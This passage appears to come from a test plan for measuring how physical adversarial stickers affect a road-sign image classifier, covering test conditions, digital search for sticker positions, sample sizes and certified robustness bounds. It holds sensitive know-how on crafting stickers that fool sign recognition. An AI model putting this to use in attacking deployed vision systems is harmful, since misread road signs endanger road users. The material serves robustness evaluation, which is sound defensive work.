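| Readability | People must still name the sign correctly |
| Distance | 1.5, 3, 6, 9 and 12 metres |
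| Angle | From 50° left to 50° right, in steps of 10° |
| Light | Daylight, dusk, and headlights at night |
| Comparison signs | Unaltered signs, and signs with plain grey stickers in the same places |

For this sign, 10% of the face is one square 22 centimetres wide or four squares 11 centimetres wide. It is necessary to test more than one total sticker area because robustness can collapse suddenly as that area grows, as it did for the rectangle-trained face networks between 15% and 25%. The grey stickers separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of covering part of the sign.

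The team should start with digital attacks, which can cover the most positions. Two squares of 7 by 7 pixels have about 228,000 pairs of positions in a 32 by 32 image, so a practical search might place one sticker at a time and then try moving each. This can miss pairs that work only together, so the team should repeat the search from different starting positions. They should then optimise the strongest designs over simulated views and print those that still work.

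Each printed design needs 165 photographs to cover five distances, 11 angles and three kinds of light. Photographs of the same sign resemble one another, so the margin of error depends mainly on the number of designs. When accuracy is near 50%, the margin is about ten points in either direction with 90 designs, as in Zhao and Stamm's study, and about 15 with 40.

A certificate is useful to add if the team also reports its assumptions. Xiang and colleagues certified 46.1% of ImageNet photographs against a 64-pixel patch, which is about as wide, relative to the image, as a single 22-centimetre sticker. A sign classifier would probably do better because it has far fewer classes. The figure would not apply to the tests with two or four stickers unless the masks allowed for them.

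An L0 test is worth running alongside these and reporting separately. If the sign just fills the image, its face covers about 850 pixels, so a budget of 10% of the face is about 85 pixels. If digital stickers within that budget reduce accuracy more than a scattered-pixel search does, the search has missed successful attacks. If the scattered pixels reduce accuracy more, the team has learned about faulty camera pixels and other isolated errors, but should not count the difference as vulnerability to stickers.

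Unlike the patch certificate, an L0 certificate makes no assumption about the number or shape of the stickers. But if the sign classifier matched the typical certified budget of seven pixels on CIFAR-10, the guarantee would cover only stickers totalling up to 0.8% of the sign's face, about the area of a square six centimetres wide. The actual protection would be smaller still, because a sticker also changes pixels that its edges only partly cover.
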